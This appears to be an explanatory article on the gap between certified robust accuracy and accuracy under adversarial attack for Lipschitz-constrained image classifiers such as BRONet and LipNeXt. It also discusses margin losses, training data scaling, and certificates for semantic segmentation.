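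## How large is the gap between certificates and attacks on trained networks?

The limits set by the data apply to every classifier. The true robust accuracy of one trained network is usually too hard to compute, but it can't be lower than certified robust accuracy or higher than accuracy under attack. The gap between these two numbers is the share of images that the certificate doesn't cover and the attack didn't break. The two numbers are comparable only if they refer to the same network, norm and radius.

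### One network, certified and attacked

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, report certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for BRONet-M, a Lipschitz-constrained image classifier. They use three ℓ2 radii that are common in research on such networks. At the smallest, 36/255, an adversary can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step. Each range in the table runs from certified accuracy to accuracy under attack.

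| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.1% | 54.3% | 41.0% |
| 36/255 | 69.9–76.1% | 40.0–47.3% | 29.2–36.3% |
| 72/255 | 55.3–69.7% | 28.7–41.0% | 19.7–31.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4–62.6% | 19.4–35.5% | 12.3–27.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap grows from 6.2 percentage points at the smallest radius to 22.2 at the largest. At the largest radius, certified accuracy is 40.7 points below accuracy without an attack. AutoAttack accounts for 18.5 of those points, so a perfect certificate could recover at most the other 22.2.

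The gap looks more consistent if we compare radii instead of accuracies. On CIFAR-10, 69.7% of predictions survive the attack at radius 72/255, and 69.9% are certified at half that radius. If we interpolate between the certified accuracies, the attack radius is about 2 to 2.5 times the certified radius at the same accuracy throughout the table. This ratio compares whole test sets, not individual images, and a stronger attack would reduce it. It roughly agrees with earlier measurements by Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, in which the certified radii of 1-Lipschitz networks averaged between 0.26 and 0.58 times the distance to the nearest adversarial input found.

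The √2 formula can't be the cause here, because BRONet uses a different bound, designed for its normalized last layer. A more likely cause is that the difference between the scores shrinks more slowly on the way to the decision boundary than the Lipschitz constant allows.

### A small gap is not enough

Lai and colleagues also list results for networks trained with interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit can take. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one of these networks has 35.3% certified accuracy and 35.4% accuracy under attack. Its certificate is almost exact on the test set, but the network classifies only 48.9% of images correctly without an attack.

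BRONet's certified accuracy is far below its accuracy under attack when the perturbation is limited per pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255. The larger version, BRONet-L, certifies 42.5% of images at that ℓ2 radius, so the converted certificate covers at most 42.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Under attack at 2/255, its accuracy is 68.8%. Two networks trained for ℓ∞ certificates have slightly lower accuracy under attack, about 66%, but their certified accuracy is about 63%. Most of BRONet's larger gap therefore comes from training for ℓ2 and using an ℓ2 certificate against an ℓ∞ adversary.

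### The highest certified accuracies

BRONet consists mostly of orthogonal layers, which preserve the ℓ2 length of any change in their input. Each such layer multiplies its input by

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a matrix with linearly independent columns. This reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of the columns and leaves the perpendicular part alone, so the length stays the same. Training can adjust V freely without breaking the constraint. For convolutions, the network applies the same formula at each frequency of the image.

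LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices directly, multiplying them at each step by another matrix that is almost exactly orthogonal. It replaces convolutions with shifts that move a quarter of the channels by one pixel. The only single-channel convolutions with small kernels that preserve the length of every input are shifts, possibly with a change of sign, so shifts are as expressive as any length-preserving convolution of this kind, up to sign. They also take little enough compute to train networks with one or two billion parameters.

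The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 perturbations. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network and parameters | Generated images | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
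| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest LipNeXt beats BRONet by 5.5 points in accuracy without an attack, but by only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at the largest radius. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size reduces certified accuracy at that radius when the training data includes no generated images. *LipNeXt* attributes the drop to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones.

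On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters has 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. The paper reports a 3-point lead over earlier work, but its table includes a BRONet with 40.7%, only 0.5 points lower. That BRONet was trained with two million generated images, while LipNeXt used none. The improvement is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt has 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. The paper doesn't report LipNeXt's accuracy under attack, so we don't know how much of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy comes from the certificate.

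### Comparison with adversarial training

In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues give 74% as the highest robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, measured by attacks, not certified. This figure is not comparable to LipNeXt's certified 81.7% because it comes from a study of ℓ∞ perturbations. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 443/255, about twelve times the ℓ2 radius at which LipNeXt certifies 81.7%.

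We can make a fairer comparison at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. In the tests by Le and colleagues described earlier, the adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 kept 73.5% accuracy after the best pointwise attack. BRONet-L keeps 21.0% under AutoAttack at this radius, but it was trained for much smaller ℓ2 perturbations. The networks trained with interval bounds are a better match because they were trained for the same norm and radius. The best of them in the list by Lai and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 35.3%, which is 38 percentage points below the WideResNet's accuracy under attack.

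A better certificate could not close this second gap, because the interval-trained network's certified accuracy is already within 0.1 points of its accuracy under attack. Nearly all of the gap comes from how robust the two networks appear to be. Training for a certificate produced a network that is easy to certify but classifies far fewer images correctly. The WideResNet may be much more robust, but the attacks only show that its robust accuracy is at most 73.5%.

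Adversarial training also has limits. According to Brau and colleagues, the 74% network needed 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The study behind it predicts a plateau at about 90%, and reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

### Larger margins under the same constant

Constraining the Lipschitz constant only helps if the margins are large as well. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* shows this by training the same 1-Lipschitz architecture with different losses. The losses divide the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. With t = 0, halving all the scores doesn't change the loss, so the network can reach a low loss with small margins. The resulting network has 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. With t = 0.1, larger scores do reduce the loss,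 and the same architecture reaches 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

Brau and colleagues describe a more direct method, which adds an extra class during training and sets its score to the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε. The extra class has the highest score exactly when the margin is too small to certify the prediction at radius ε. Training the network to score the correct class above all others, including the extra one, therefore trains it to make certifiable predictions.

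Lai and colleagues use a *logit annealing* loss, which first demands a moderate margin and then stops rewarding larger ones:

1. Subtract 2 from the correct class's score.
2. Divide all the scores by 0.75 and convert them to probabilities with softmax.
3. If the correct class now has probability p, the loss is −0.75 · (1 − p)⁵ · log p.

For a two-class network whose score vector is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, this compares with ordinary cross-entropy as follows:

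| Margin | Certified radius | Cross-entropy | Logit annealing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Raising the margin from 0 to 0.6 is enough to certify a radius of 108/255, and it reduces the new loss almost three times as much as it reduces cross-entropy. Raising the margin beyond 2 barely reduces the new loss further, so training can concentrate on other images.

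On a small ten-layer network, replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 77.5% to 76.9%. At the same radius, certified accuracy fell from 43.0% to 42.5% for BRONet-L, whose training already included another method of increasing margins.

Higher certified accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a tighter certificate. In a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the margin can grow because the slope of the scores gets closer to the maximum the constant allows, which brings the certified distance closer to the true distance from the input to the decision boundary. It can also grow because the boundary has moved further from the input, which makes the network more robust. We would have to attack the networks before and after the change of loss to tell these two effects apart.

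### More training data

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also measures how certified accuracy depends on the amount of training data. The experiments used subsets of the CIFAR-10 training images, with k times as many epochs for a subset k times smaller, so the amount of computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points to certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Increasing only the computation helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

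The gain from each doubling of the data can't stay constant. Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggest an S-shaped curve, in which accuracy starts near chance with very little data, rises steadily with each doubling, and flattens as it approaches 100%.

Generated images have so far raised certified accuracy by less than the rule of 5 points per doubling of the data predicts. Adding four million of them to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images increases the data about 81-fold, or by 6.3 doublings, so the rule predicts a gain of about 32 points, which would take BRONet above 100%. BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 7.7 points, from 70.6% to 78.3%, or about 1.2 points per doubling. Possible reasons are that generated images are less useful than real ones and that the network stayed the same size.

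Even so, the data made more difference than the type of layer. Lai and colleagues trained seven networks on generated images with the same loss and nearly the same architecture, but used a different method in each to enforce the Lipschitz constraint in the convolutional layers. Their certified accuracies at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%, although some networks had fewer layers because of memory limits.

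Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a large margin, but capacity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle at the current amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports a 1-Lipschitz network without convolutions that certified nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, more than twice the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results above (108/255). The network therefore had enough capacity to fit the training set robustly, but it did much worse on test images.

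Another experiment in the paper suggests why robust generalization needs more data. It split the images into 3,072 perpendicular components, ordered from most to least variance, and removed the first 512, which left only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached 85% accuracy on what was left, but a 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy was only 9%, about chance level. A small perturbation can erase these faint patterns, so a robust classifier has to learn from the stronger ones instead.

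### Changes that no input can produce

The gap has an additional source in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies one Lipschitz constant L to the network's entire output. An input perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can move the output by at most L · ε, and the adversary must divide this movement among the pixels.

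If R_i is the certified radius of pixel i on its own, the adversary can change the predictions for a set of pixels only if the sum of their R_i² is at most ε². To find the largest possible number of errors, we sort the correctly classified pixels by radius and count how many squares we can add, starting with the smallest, before the total exceeds ε². For example, if every pixel has a radius of 0.01 and ε is 0.1, no pixel is certified individually at ε. But the predictions for at most 100 pixels can change, since 100 · 0.01² = 0.1², and that is 0.01% of an image with a million pixels.

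This bound assumes that the adversary can move the output in any direction, which is usually false. Suppose the input is a single number x, and two pixels have the scores

1 + x/√2 and 1 − x/√2,

where a positive score is correct and a tie counts as an error. At x = 0, both pixels are correct. The pair of scores has Lipschitz constant 1, so the bound allows one error at ε = 1 and two at ε = 1.41. In reality, it takes a perturbation of 1.41 to cause even one error, and no perturbation can cause two, because lowering one score raises the other.

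Massena and colleagues compared their certificates with attacks on 500 photographs of pets, using the most damaging of three attacks for each image. The gap between certified pixel accuracy and pixel accuracy under attack grew with ε. They suggest that this is partly because larger output changes are less likely to be reachable, and partly because the attacks may miss the worst perturbation. Accounting for the fact that each output pixel depends mainly on nearby parts of the image could tighten the bound.

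The certificate is very fast because it ignores which changes are reachable. On street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, it guaranteed 81.8% pixel accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and took about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing with a different network guaranteed 83.1% but took 62 seconds. At a radius of 0.17, smoothing guaranteed 84.8% and the certificate 77.3%. To separate the effect of the certificate from that of the network, Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network on the pet photographs. At a radius of 0.1, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to give a better guarantee than the certificate.

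They also tested a network that marks polyps in endoscopy images. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, enough to change one colour value by about 26 of its 255 steps, the certificate guarantees only that the network misses no more than 61% of polyp pixels on average. At 0.3, the limit rises to 87%. The network runs in about 0.05 seconds, fast enough to use during a procedure, but these guarantees are too weak to rule out serious errors. An attack on the same images would help show whether perturbations of this size can cause that many errors or the bound overestimates them.
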